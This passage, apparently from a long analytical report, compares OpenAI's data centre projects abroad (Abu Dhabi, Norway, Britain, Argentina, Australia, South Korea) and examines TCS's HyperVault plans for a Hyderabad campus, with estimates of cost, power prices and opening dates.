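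### Abu Dhabi

The Abu Dhabi project came out of President Trump's visit to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in May 2025. The two governments announced a 5 GW campus there, starting with a 1 GW data centre. It would be the largest of its kind outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the consortium building and investing in the campus. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42.

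A week later OpenAI announced that the 1 GW would be Stargate UAE. G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it together, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI to operate new AI cluster in Abu Dhabi’s Stargate UAE project*. Nvidia would supply the chips, and Cisco, a network equipment maker, would provide the connections and cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore has a larger role than in India, where it is only a customer.

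The 1 GW should cost $30 billion, according to a September 2026 Reuters report that The Straits Times carried as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). That is less than Epoch AI's $38 billion for a fully equipped gigawatt but far more than its $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works, so the $30 billion probably includes most of the computers. The partners have not published how they will split the cost.

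The UAE deal was also a bargain between governments. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American sites in return for American chips. TCS and OpenAI made no comparable arrangement, and neither announced any role for the US government.

OpenAI said the UAE cluster could also serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. Most of India is within that range. Mumbai is about 2,000 km from Abu Dhabi, so a signal would take at least 0.02 seconds for the round trip, compared with 0.14 seconds to Abilene. Abu Dhabi could therefore serve Indian users almost as fast as a local site, but it could not keep their data in India. This makes data residency an even stronger reason for the TCS deal.

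### Getting American chips to the UAE

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, partly to keep them from reaching China. For much of 2025 the Abu Dhabi project depended on licences that the Commerce Department had not yet granted.

In October 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies with projects in the UAE, including Oracle, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). The following month the department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if G42 met security and reporting requirements, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. A rack of 72 such chips draws about 132 kW, so 35,000 would need around 64 MW, or about a third of the first 200 MW. The partners would need chips approved for Oracle or someone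 else to fill the rest.

A new rule removed much of this obstacle in July 2026. Approved organisations in the UAE can now receive advanced chips without a licence, according to *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* by Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026). The list includes Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42. It also includes OpenAI, Oracle and their Emirati subsidiaries, according to Global Sanctions' *US eases UAE export controls* (2026).

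G42 and Core42 will lose their approval unless they become American companies by 10 April 2027. OpenAI and Oracle face no such deadline, but their approval may not be enough, because the company receiving the chips and every organisation using them must be on the list, according to Egan and colleagues. If G42 dropped off the list and still received or used the chips, the project would need licences again.

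The rule also moved the UAE into a group of countries that get easier export terms, which has included India since 2018. Export controls could still change, but TCS's project did not begin with the licensing problem that delayed the project in Abu Dhabi.

### War and the first 200 megawatts

War became a more serious threat to the Abu Dhabi site than export controls. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. The attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

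Six people told Reuters that by September the UAE was revising its plans for the 5 GW campus. It would probably spread the later data centres around the country instead of putting them on one 26-square-kilometre site. Officials were also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings. Two people said construction of the first phase would continue with some added protection. G42 told Reuters that work was going as planned but that it kept the project's details under "continuous review".

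OpenAI's 1 GW seems safer than the other 4 GW because the partners had already started building it, but Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or schedule. The war also gives OpenAI a reason to seek a second location in the region, although OpenAI has not linked the Indian deal to the conflict.

The first 200 MW is running late. UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*, a page on a promotional site, gave the third quarter of 2026 as the opening date. In early December, G42's data centre company, Khazna, announced that it had finished the two buildings for this capacity. It was about to start testing their power, cooling and control systems before putting the site into service, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

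The first-phase buildings are complete, but commissioning only starts in December. OpenAI originally promised that 200 MW would "go live in 2026", and it may well miss that date by a few months. Some coverage, such as Nagraj (2026) in *UAE–US AI Campus*, presents the first phase as complete, which could give the impression that the site is already working. Khazna is preparing to build the next phase.

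OpenAI's ties with Abu Dhabi extend beyond the data centre. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, the company signed further agreements there on energy, investment and public services, and Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. An Emirati government that invests in OpenAI, hosts its computers and buys its software has several reasons to see the project through, as well as the money to do so.

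### Norway

OpenAI announced its first European site in July 2025, at Kvandal near Narvik in northern Norway. The developers were Nscale, a British company that builds data centres and rents out AI chips, and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a 230 MW site with "ambitions" to add 290 MW, for a total of 520 MW. The site was to have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 and run entirely on renewable power, mostly local hydropower.

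Nscale and Aker were to own the site equally. OpenAI wrote that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", with an option to take more later. That wording shows interest but does not commit OpenAI to renting anything.

In April 2026 Nscale announced that it would install more than 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips at Narvik and rent them to Microsoft from 2027, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. OpenAI had expected to rent that capacity. In March 2026, Aker had exchanged its half of the joint venture for a larger stake in Nscale, becoming Nscale's biggest shareholder.

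OpenAI denied that it was pulling out. A spokesperson told ITPro, "We are moving ahead with our plans in Norway," and said the company would get its computing there through Microsoft. That may be true, but the arrangement greatly weakens OpenAI's connection to the site, because Microsoft has the contract with Nscale and decides how to use the chips. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of the capacity it will get. ITPro noted that the partners also seemed to have dropped the Stargate Norway name.

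OpenAI did not explain the change. Its weak credit is one likely reason, since Nscale could borrow more easily against a lease with Microsoft. OpenAI had also agreed in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Norwegian capacity bought from Microsoft would probably count towards that total, whereas a separate lease with Nscale would have been an additional commitment.

By September 2026, the Norwegian contractor Hent had contracts for three buildings with a combined 100 MW and had started work, with completion planned for 2027, according to Fenstad (2026) in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*. If a rack of 72 Rubin chips draws 240 kW, Microsoft's order of 30,000 chips would need about 100 MW, which is about the capacity of these buildings. That is less than half of the 230 MW that OpenAI had announced, and the buildings will open after all 100,000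 chips were supposed to be in place.

Fenstad still calls OpenAI a customer of the site. That fits OpenAI's statement if "customer" here means an indirect customer, and nothing in the article suggests that OpenAI has since signed its own lease.

### Britain

Stargate UK was a much smaller project. OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced it in September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain. OpenAI would use about 8,000 Nvidia chips at first and perhaps 31,000 later, at sites in north-east England that included Cobalt Park, near Newcastle. OpenAI never disclosed the project's expected cost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026).

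The companies gave Stargate UK's size in chips rather than megawatts. Nscale's plan for Norway allowed 230 MW for 100,000 chips, or 2.3 kW each. At that rate, Stargate UK would have needed about 18 MW at first and 71 MW at full size. Newer chips use more power, but even with them the full project would have been about as large as OpenAI's first phase in India.

The two projects had nearly the same purpose. OpenAI wanted local computing in Britain so that public services, banks and other regulated customers could use its models without sending data to the United States. Britain is therefore the best test of whether OpenAI will keep paying for such a site when conditions are poor.

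OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*. It said the project would go ahead when regulation and the cost of energy allowed long-term investment, but gave no date. It also said it would keep expanding its London office and honour its agreement to help the UK government adopt AI.

The energy complaint is well founded. Industrial electricity in Britain costs more than four times as much as in the United States or Norway, according to The Next Web. Connecting a new site to the grid is also slow. A developer can put up a building in 18 to 24 months but may wait three to eight years for power. Requests for connections rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, and data centres made up an estimated 75 GW of that.

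OpenAI did not say which regulation it meant. The Next Web thought it was copyright, because the British government had delayed new rules on whether AI companies may train models on protected works without permission. It argued that a data centre in Britain could expose OpenAI to British law. This is possible, but copyright seems a weaker explanation than energy. OpenAI would have used the site to run models already trained elsewhere, and it was expanding its London research office at the same time, which also brings it under British law.

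The Next Web also said that OpenAI's plan to list its shares would encourage the company to avoid open-ended projects abroad. But it saw the pause as a local exception rather than part of a wider retreat. News from Norway a week later made that harder to believe.

Problems at another Nscale site in Britain support the complaint about the grid. *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Microsoft agreed in 2025 to lease computing capacity at a planned data centre in Loughton, north-east of London, but withdrew in October 2026. The site was due to open in 2027, but the grid cannot supply it until the 2030s, according to a Telegraph report cited in Røise's *Microsoft trekker seg ut av stor Nscale-avtale* (2026). Nscale is looking for another source of power and now needs another large customer.

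Røise writes that OpenAI had also planned to use Loughton, but The Next Web mentions only the north-eastern sites. In April, ITPro relayed a Bloomberg report that Google would rent capacity in London that OpenAI had given up. If Google did agree to that, British conditions did not deter every tenant, and OpenAI's own finances probably contributed to the pause. But if the capacity was at Loughton, Google too would have to wait for electricity.

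### Agreements at an earlier stage

In October 2025 OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a data centre in Patagonia, in southern Argentina, that could reach 500 MW and cost up to $25 billion. That is $50 billion per gigawatt, enough to include the chips. But a letter of intent normally does not oblige anyone to build, and in May 2026 Argentina's Economy Ministry said it had not received a formal application to its incentive scheme for large investments. A project this expensive would benefit greatly from the scheme, so the lack of an application suggests that the partners were far from starting work.

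OpenAI made early agreements in South Korea the same month. Samsung and SK group companies would explore building data centres with it, and the South Korean government put the initial capacity at 20 MW. The supply of memory chips probably mattered more to OpenAI, since Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's advanced memory.

In Australia, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the data centre operator NextDC in December 2025. NextDC would build a campus in western Sydney for about A$7 billion ($4.6 billion), on a site it had planned for roughly 550 MW. The cost works out to about $8 million per MW, which is close to what HyperVault expects to spend in Hyderabad and too little to include chips. If the project goes ahead, it would therefore resemble the Indian one, with a local company providing the building and OpenAI renting space in it.

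The German project is mainly a way to sell software. In September 2025, OpenAI agreed to offer its models to the German public sector through the business software company SAP, which planned to expand its cloud in Germany to 4,000 AI chips. At the Norwegian site's ratio of power to chips, those would need only about 9 MW. In Japan, OpenAI's main joint venture with SoftBank sells AI services to businesses. Neither arrangement is a data centre deal like the one with TCS.

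### The sites compared

The table leaves out Germany and Japan. The British figures in megawatts are estimates from the number of chips.

| Site | First phase | Ceiling | Who builds and pays | OpenAI's role | How firm | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 100 MW | 1 GW | HyperVault pays for the building; the companies have not said who buys the chips | first customer | 100 MW committed, the rest optional | Hyderabad campus announced, September 2026 |
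| Abu Dhabi | 200 MW | 1 GW | G42 builds; about $30 billion for 1 GW, division not published | operator, with Oracle | under construction, with both governments' support | first buildings finished, December 2026 |
| Norway | 230 MW | 520 MW | Nscale | planned tenant, now a customer of Microsoft | Microsoft has a contract; OpenAI has announced no lease of its own | 100 MW of buildings under construction, September 2026 |
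| Britain | 8,000 chips (about 18 MW) | 31,000 chips (about 71 MW) | Nscale, with chips from Nvidia | planned tenant | plan only | paused, April 2026 |
| Argentina | not stated | 500 MW | Sur Energy would lead; up to $25 billion | possible tenant | letter of intent | no formal application by May 2026 |
| Australia | not stated | about 550 MW | NextDC; about A$7 billion | possible tenant | memorandum of understanding | signed, December 2025 |
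| South Korea | 20 MW | not stated | Samsung and SK companies | partner | early agreements | signed, October 2025 |

OpenAI has avoided paying for buildings abroad, as it has mostly done at home. In every country on the list, a local company or a specialist developer was to build the data centre. This helps explain how OpenAI could announce so many projects in eight months of 2025, and why dropping some of them seems to have cost it little.

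The megawatt figures are not strictly comparable. Telecompaper describes Abu Dhabi's first phase as 200 MW of "computing capacity", which suggests IT load, while India's 100 MW could be either IT load or total power. If India's figure is total power and its PUE is 1.3, Abu Dhabi's first phase would have about 2.6 times the IT load, rather than twice.

### Was India one of OpenAI's largest commitments abroad?

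Some reports in February 2026 called the TCS agreement one of OpenAI's largest infrastructure commitments outside the United States. Whether that was right depends on which capacity counts as a commitment.

When OpenAI announced the deal, India's first phase ranked third among the five overseas projects that had stated one, behind Norway's at 230 MW and Abu Dhabi's at 200 MW. It was well ahead of Britain's and South Korea's. The Argentine and Australian projects had no stated first phase. Describing the Indian project as "one of the largest" is not false, but third out of five is a modest basis for it.

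India compares better on planned maximum size, where its 1 GW equals Stargate UAE's and is nearly twice the Australian, Norwegian or Argentine figure. The reports were probably referring to this measure. But only the first 100 MW in India is committed, whereas the partners in Abu Dhabi announced a 1 GW project and are already preparing to build beyond the first 200 MW.

By December 2026 India had moved up to second among the projects that have a stated first phase and in which OpenAI still has a direct role. This was because OpenAI gave up its direct role in Norway, not because the Indian project grew. If OpenAI gets more than 100 MW from Microsoft at Narvik, Norway would still supply it with more computing power than India, though it would not be the larger commitment.

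India's lead over the other surviving projects is also less certain than it appears in the table. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of Abu Dhabi's first phase it will use. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the full site could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to advanced AI, and UAE Preferred describes it as serving American companies in general. If OpenAI used only half of the first 200 MW, it would have 100 MW there, as much as TCS has promised it in India.

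The Indian deal is small compared with OpenAI's original American goal of 10 GW.

| | First phase | Share of 10 GW | Ceiling | Share of 10 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 100 MW | 1% | 1 GW | 10% |
| Abu Dhabi | 200 MW | 2% | 1 GW | 10% |
| Both | 300 MW | 3% | 2 GW | 20% |

India's first phase is equivalent to 0.5% of the 20 GW or so that OpenAI had probably secured in the United States by August 2026, and the full gigawatt to 5%. The two overseas first phases together would supply half as much power as Abilene was already using in April. These comparisons are of size only, since the overseas sites do not seem to count towards the American goal.

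The description in the February reports was therefore accurate but easy to misread, because OpenAI has made so few firm commitments abroad that a fairly small one can rank near the top.

### Would Britain's power problem arise in India?

Electricity prices should be much less of a problem in India than in Britain. Large industrial customers in India typically pay around ₹7 to ₹9 per kilowatt-hour, depending on the state, which is 7.5 to 9.5 US cents at September 2026 exchange rates. The American average is about 8.5 cents, and if Britain's price is four times that, it is about 34 cents.

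A site with 100 MW of IT load and a PUE of 1.3 would use 1.14 billion kilowatt-hours a year at full power.

| | Approximate industrial price per kWh | Yearly electricity bill |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8.5 cents | $97 million |
| India | 7.5 to 9.5 cents | $85 million to $108 million |
| Britain | 34 cents | $387 million |

Running the site in Britain would cost about $290 million a year more than in the United States, which is more than half the roughly $520 million a year for servers and networks. In India, the difference from American prices is at most a few per cent of the cost of the computers.

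HyperVault has not published its prices, which may differ from these averages. Even if OpenAI paid 50% more than the upper Indian price, its bill would be about $162 million, less than half the British one.

The wait for a grid connection is harder to judge. HyperVault's 18-month building schedule doesn't guarantee that power will be ready when the building is, since British developers can build almost as fast and still wait years for a connection. Much will depend on how quickly HyperVault can get connected at the site it chooses.

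### Regulation and cash

India has tried harder than Britain to attract foreign AI companies, most clearly through its tax holiday, and its data rules create some of the demand for a local site.

But copyright law is as unsettled in India as in Britain. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024 for using its articles to train ChatGPT. OpenAI argued in January 2025 that Indian courts had no jurisdiction, partly because its servers were outside the country. That argument will be harder to make once OpenAI runs its models in an Indian data centre. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed making AI companies pay royalties for training on copyrighted work.

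OpenAI signed with TCS two months after that proposal. If copyright uncertainty were enough to stop it from using a foreign data centre, it would have had good reason to wait in India too. This is another sign that electricity and money mattered more than copyright in Britain.

Money is the reason most likely to apply in India. OpenAI left the lease in Norway to Microsoft even though the country has cheap, renewable power and a cool climate, so high energy prices cannot explain that decision. OpenAI's limited credit and existing commitments can explain it, and both would limit the company in any country.

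OpenAI should be able to afford the rent in India, but the computers will cost far more. It could use the same solution as in Norway, with Microsoft, Oracle or another company with better credit installing the chips in HyperVault's building and renting them to OpenAI. OpenAI would still have its computing in India, but as the customer of another tenant.

TCS describes the first 100 MW in India as committed, an advantage Nscale lacked in Norway, where OpenAI only "welcomed the opportunity" to rent. TCS is also a customer and reseller of OpenAI's software, so OpenAI might damage that relationship if it dropped the data centre.

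If OpenAI pulled out, HyperVault might still find another tenant. Microsoft took over the expansion site at Abilene and the capacity at Narvik, both within weeks of the news that OpenAI would not take them. But Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton suggests that large tenants will not wait indefinitely for a site without power. HyperVault would therefore have a much better chance of replacing OpenAI if it already had a grid connection.

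## From agreement to construction, March to December 2026

In the nine months after the signing, HyperVault lined up suppliers and secured land for a campus in Hyderabad. But by early December, neither TCS nor OpenAI had said where OpenAI's 100 MW would go, when it would open or whether construction had begun. If OpenAI's capacity is in Hyderabad, the earliest handover would be about March 2028, based on HyperVault's building schedule.

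### What TCS told investors

TCS gave its fullest update on the results call of 9 April. Krithivasan listed "land parcel finalizations" among HyperVault's achievements that quarter, according to TCS's *Financial Results Q4 & Full Year FY 2026 Conference Call* (2026). Subramanian said talks with AI companies and hyperscalers had moved on to design, security, checks on possible sites and commercial terms. She was describing customers in general, but if she was including OpenAI, it and TCS were still settling the site and some of the terms seven weeks after announcing their deal.

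Subramanian also named HyperVault's suppliers. Three are Tata companies (Tata Power, Tata Projects and Tata Communications), and the others include GE, Honeywell, ABB and Siemens. Together they cover construction, power, cooling, control systems and networks. She described only one agreement, a memorandum of understanding with the Swiss engineering company ABB, and such memorandums usually don't oblige either side to buy anything.

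The only spending TCS linked to OpenAI on the call had little to do with data centres. Seksaria, the finance chief, said partnerships with companies such as OpenAI, AMD and the software company ServiceNow, together with extra marketing, had reduced the quarter's operating margin by half a percentage point. On revenue of $7.6 billion, that is about $38 million for the partnerships and marketing combined. He said the money went into joint products and sales, and gave no figure for construction.

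In May, the chairman, N Chandrasekaran, still described the data centre as a plan, writing in the annual report that TCS would build India's first AI-focused data centre, according to Rediff's *How TCS Is Building The 'Infrastructure Of Intelligence'* (2026). It may not be the first, since Reliance expected to start operating its Jamnagar campus in the second half of 2026.

OpenAI did not come up on the July call, and no analyst asked about HyperVault. TCS's *Transcript for Earnings Conference Call* (2026) records one new claim by Krithivasan, that HyperVault's partnerships had helped TCS win two very large IT services contracts from new business that quarter. This is the first evidence for TCS's argument that data centres would bring in other work, but he did not name the clients or explain how a business with no data centre had helped. The clients may be suppliers rather than tenants. ABB,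 for example, gave TCS a new contract that quarter.

TCS also announced a partnership with Anthropic on the July call that includes 50,000 licences for Claude models, joint industry products and joint selling. Krithivasan did not mention data centre space as part of it, and OpenAI was still the only AI partner TCS had named as a tenant.

TCS published its next results on 8 October, according to IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026). In an interview published four days later, Subramanian said only that the company was "making progress on HyperVault", according to Business Standard's *No impact of Tata Sons board tussle on TCS* (2026). Asked about a boardroom dispute at Tata Sons, the holding company that controls TCS, he said it had not affected business and that no customer had raised it.

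### AMD and the choice of chips

TCS's agreement with AMD is the best indication, though a weak one, of which chips OpenAI might use in India. In February 2026, HyperVault and AMD agreed to develop a rack design based on AMD's Helios system, which combines AMD's MI455X AI chips with its ordinary processors and networking equipment. The companies also promised a standard design that they can offer to customers for data centres of up to 200 MW. TCS announced no chip order, site, customer or date.

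OpenAI has its own agreement with AMD, made in October 2025, to deploy 6 GW of AMD chips over several years. The first 1 GW, planned for the second half of 2026, will use the MI450 series, which includes the MI455X. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing, in stages that depend partly on how many chips it deploys. OpenAI therefore has a good reason to deploy AMD chips, and India is a possible location. The first 100 MW there would account for less than 2% of the 6 GW.

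Neither TCS nor AMD has connected the two agreements, though. They presented Helios as a system for Indian businesses and the country's national AI programme. The blueprint's 200 MW matches the upper end of what Subramanian said a typical customer wanted, so it would suit many possible tenants. OpenAI also buys chips from Nvidia.

HyperVault will need to know who is supplying the chips before it can finish designing OpenAI's building. Helios racks are about twice as wide as Nvidia's, and the two systems need different layouts for power and cooling. HyperVault can prepare the land and the grid connection before then, but it would risk expensive changes if it also fitted out the computer halls.

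### The Hyderabad campus

On 5 September 2026, HyperVault announced it had secured 264 acres (just over a square kilometre) for a campus of up to 1 GW in Hyderabad, the capital of the southern state of Telangana. TCS said the campus would serve "frontier AI companies and hyperscalers", which would use it to train and run models. HyperVault will build it in phases as customers order capacity.

The Pioneer's *Tata group to build 1GW AI data centre campus in Hyderabad* (2026) quotes Telangana's IT minister, D Sridhar Babu, as saying that the state competed with five others for the project. He traced the agreement to a conversation in Davos in January between Chandrasekaran and the state's chief minister, A Revanth Reddy. The state government's support should help with permits and grid connections, which can delay a data centre more than construction does.

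It is less clear how firm the agreement is. Times of Oman's *TCS-HyperVault signs MoU with Telangana for Rs 70,000 crore AI data centre* (2026) called it a memorandum of understanding. TCS wrote that HyperVault had "secured" the land, but did not say whether HyperVault had bought, leased or only reserved it. The land is probably more certain than the rest of the plan, because TCS described it as already obtained but said the capacity and investment would depend on demand.

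The state and TCS expect the project to create about 7,000 direct and indirect jobs, The Pioneer reported. That works out to ₹10 crore of investment per job, or a little over $1 million. The jobs figure probably includes construction workers and suppliers' staff, so it is a poor guide to how many people will work at the campus once it is running.

TCS also promised "water-neutral design principles". A water-neutral site can still use a lot of water, because it usually offsets what it consumes, for example by recycling waste water or refilling local reservoirs. If the full campus evaporated water to remove all its heat, it would lose about 36 million litres a day. TCS did not publish how much water it expects the campus to use or explain how HyperVault would offset it. *TCS commits $7.4B to a one-gigawatt AI campus in Hyderabad* (Stan, 2026) contrasted the promise with European Union rules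 that require data centres to report their water use every year. Without similar reporting in Hyderabad, outsiders will find it hard to check whether the campus is water-neutral.

### Is this where OpenAI's 100 MW will go?

TCS did not name a customer for the campus, and OpenAI has not said it will use the site, but there are good reasons to think it might. Hyderabad is the only site HyperVault has announced, and OpenAI is the only data centre customer TCS has named. If HyperVault keeps to its policy of building only for committed customers, the first building in Hyderabad will be for either OpenAI or an unannounced customer. The campus's maximum capacity of 1 GW also matches the figure in the OpenAI deal.

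That match is weak evidence, because TCS was already planning a gigawatt of capacity in October 2025, before it had any customer. There are also signs that HyperVault plans to use other sites. In April, five months before the Hyderabad announcement, Krithivasan spoke of land parcels in the plural. TCS also describes HyperVault's eventual capacity as more than 1 GW, which is more than the Hyderabad campus would hold.

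OpenAI could reasonably accept whichever site gets power first, since both Mumbai and Hyderabad would keep data in India. A site near Mumbai would be closer to many of India's undersea cables and to the headquarters of its largest banks. But Hyderabad is only about 600 km away, which adds at least 0.006 seconds to a round trip, too little for a ChatGPT user to notice.

### When it could open

Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Hub Powers 1GW Campus in Hyderabad*, gave 2 June 2028 as the target for inaugurating the campus. TCS's announcement contains no opening date, so the target is not official. The date is plausible, however. It is the anniversary of Telangana's founding as a state, which suggests it came from the state government rather than a construction schedule. Hart also valued the ₹70,000 crore at $8.2 billion, which implies an out-of-date exchange rate.

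HyperVault's own plan implies a similar date. The company aims to finish construction within 18 months of getting the land, which would be March 2028 counting from the September announcement, or somewhat earlier if it got the land before then.

| Milestone | Date |
|---|---|
| First revenue, as TCS expected in October 2025 | April to October 2027 |
| First Hyderabad building, if construction takes 18 months | March 2028 |
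| Reported inauguration | 2 June 2028 |
| First Hyderabad building, if construction takes 24 months | September 2028 |

A first building in Hyderabad would therefore open at least five months after the latest date TCS originally gave for its first revenue. March 2028 would still fall in the 2027–28 financial year, which ends that month, but any delay would push the revenue into the next year. The revenue would also fall in the next year if HyperVault did not hand over the building before the reported inauguration date.

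TCS could still meet its original schedule at another site. If one of the land parcels Krithivasan mentioned in April was ready for construction that month, the 18 months would end in October 2027. Building work would have to be well under way by now, which is unlikely because TCS usually publicises much smaller steps and hasn't announced any.

The 18-month target is also ambitious for a company that has never built a data centre. HyperVault depends on the local grid company for its power connections, and large building projects in India need an environmental clearance before work starts. TCS has not said how far HyperVault has got with either. Its suppliers and other Tata companies have the relevant experience, which reduces the risk.

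The full campus is much further off. HyperVault originally expected to take five to seven years to reach a gigawatt. Counting from September 2026, it would get there between 2031 and 2033, if customers order all of the capacity.

### What the ₹70,000 crore covers

The Hyderabad budget exceeds TCS's first estimate by a larger percentage in rupees than in dollars, because the rupee fell from about 88 per dollar in late 2025 to about 95 in September 2026.

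| Cost of 1 GW | October 2025 | September 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| In dollars | $6 billion to $7 billion | up to $7.4 billion | 6% to 23% |
| In rupees | about ₹53,000 crore to ₹62,000 crore | up to ₹70,000 crore | 14% to 33% |

This does not necessarily mean construction has become more expensive. The September figure is a maximum, and it covers managing the campus as well as building it. It also includes spending by HyperVault's partners, whom TCS did not name. One of them could be a power company building its own equipment for the site. Without a breakdown, the two figures are only roughly comparable.

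The budget almost certainly leaves out the computers. At Epoch AI's prices, they would bring the cost of the whole campus to more than $33 billion, and tenants or their suppliers would have to provide more than three-quarters of that.

TCS and TPG would provide at most ₹18,000 crore, which Hart described as a "concrete financial anchor" for the project. Even the full amount would cover only 26% of the Hyderabad budget. The other ₹52,000 crore, or about $5.5 billion, would have to come from lenders and other partners.

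The first 100 MW, whose share of the budget is ₹7,000 crore, is much easier to fund. If TCS and TPG provided 26% of that and TCS paid 51% of their contribution, TCS would put in about ₹930 crore, or roughly $100 million. TCS's operations generated $1.6 billion of cash in the first three months of 2026. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to delay OpenAI's first phase, at least for the building.

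### From a finished building to working computers

A ribbon-cutting in 2028 would not mean that ChatGPT was running there. Several steps separate a finished data centre from one that can answer users' questions:

1. **Connecting the power.** The grid company switches on the supply, and engineers test the transformers, batteries and backup generators.
2. **Testing the building.** Engineers run large electric heaters in the empty halls to imitate the heat of the computers. They then cut the grid supply on purpose to check that the backup power and the cooling keep working.
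3. **Handing over.** The tenant accepts the building, and rent usually starts around this point.
4. **Installing the computers.** Technicians move in racks that can weigh more than a tonne each and connect them to power, cooling pipes and network cables. They must clean the pipes thoroughly first, because dirt can block the narrow channels that cool the chips.
5. **Testing the computers.** The chips run at full load for days or weeks so that faulty parts fail before customers depend on them.
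6. **Starting the service.** OpenAI installs its models, checks security and gradually sends users' requests to the site.

In early December 2026, Khazna was about to start the second step at the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi.

In India, HyperVault would be responsible for the first three steps. OpenAI, or whichever company supplies the chips, would be responsible for most of the rest, although TCS hopes to earn fees for installing the equipment. HyperVault could therefore report its first revenue months before OpenAI served anyone from the site.

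As a rough illustration, a team installing 20 racks a week would need about five months to install the roughly 417 racks that 100 MW could support. If HyperVault handed over the whole building in March 2028, the last racks would be in place in August, and testing would add more time. OpenAI could start using the first racks before the rest were installed, or HyperVault could hand over one hall at a time. Even so, a Hyderabad site would probably not run at its full 100 MW before the second half of 2028.

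Delays at this stage are expensive because the computers cost much more than the building. If the servers and networks cost $2.6 billion and last five years, their owner loses about $43 million of their value each month they sit idle. The rent would be only around $8 million to $12 million a month. Whoever buys the chips therefore has a strong reason not to take delivery until HyperVault has a reliable handover date.
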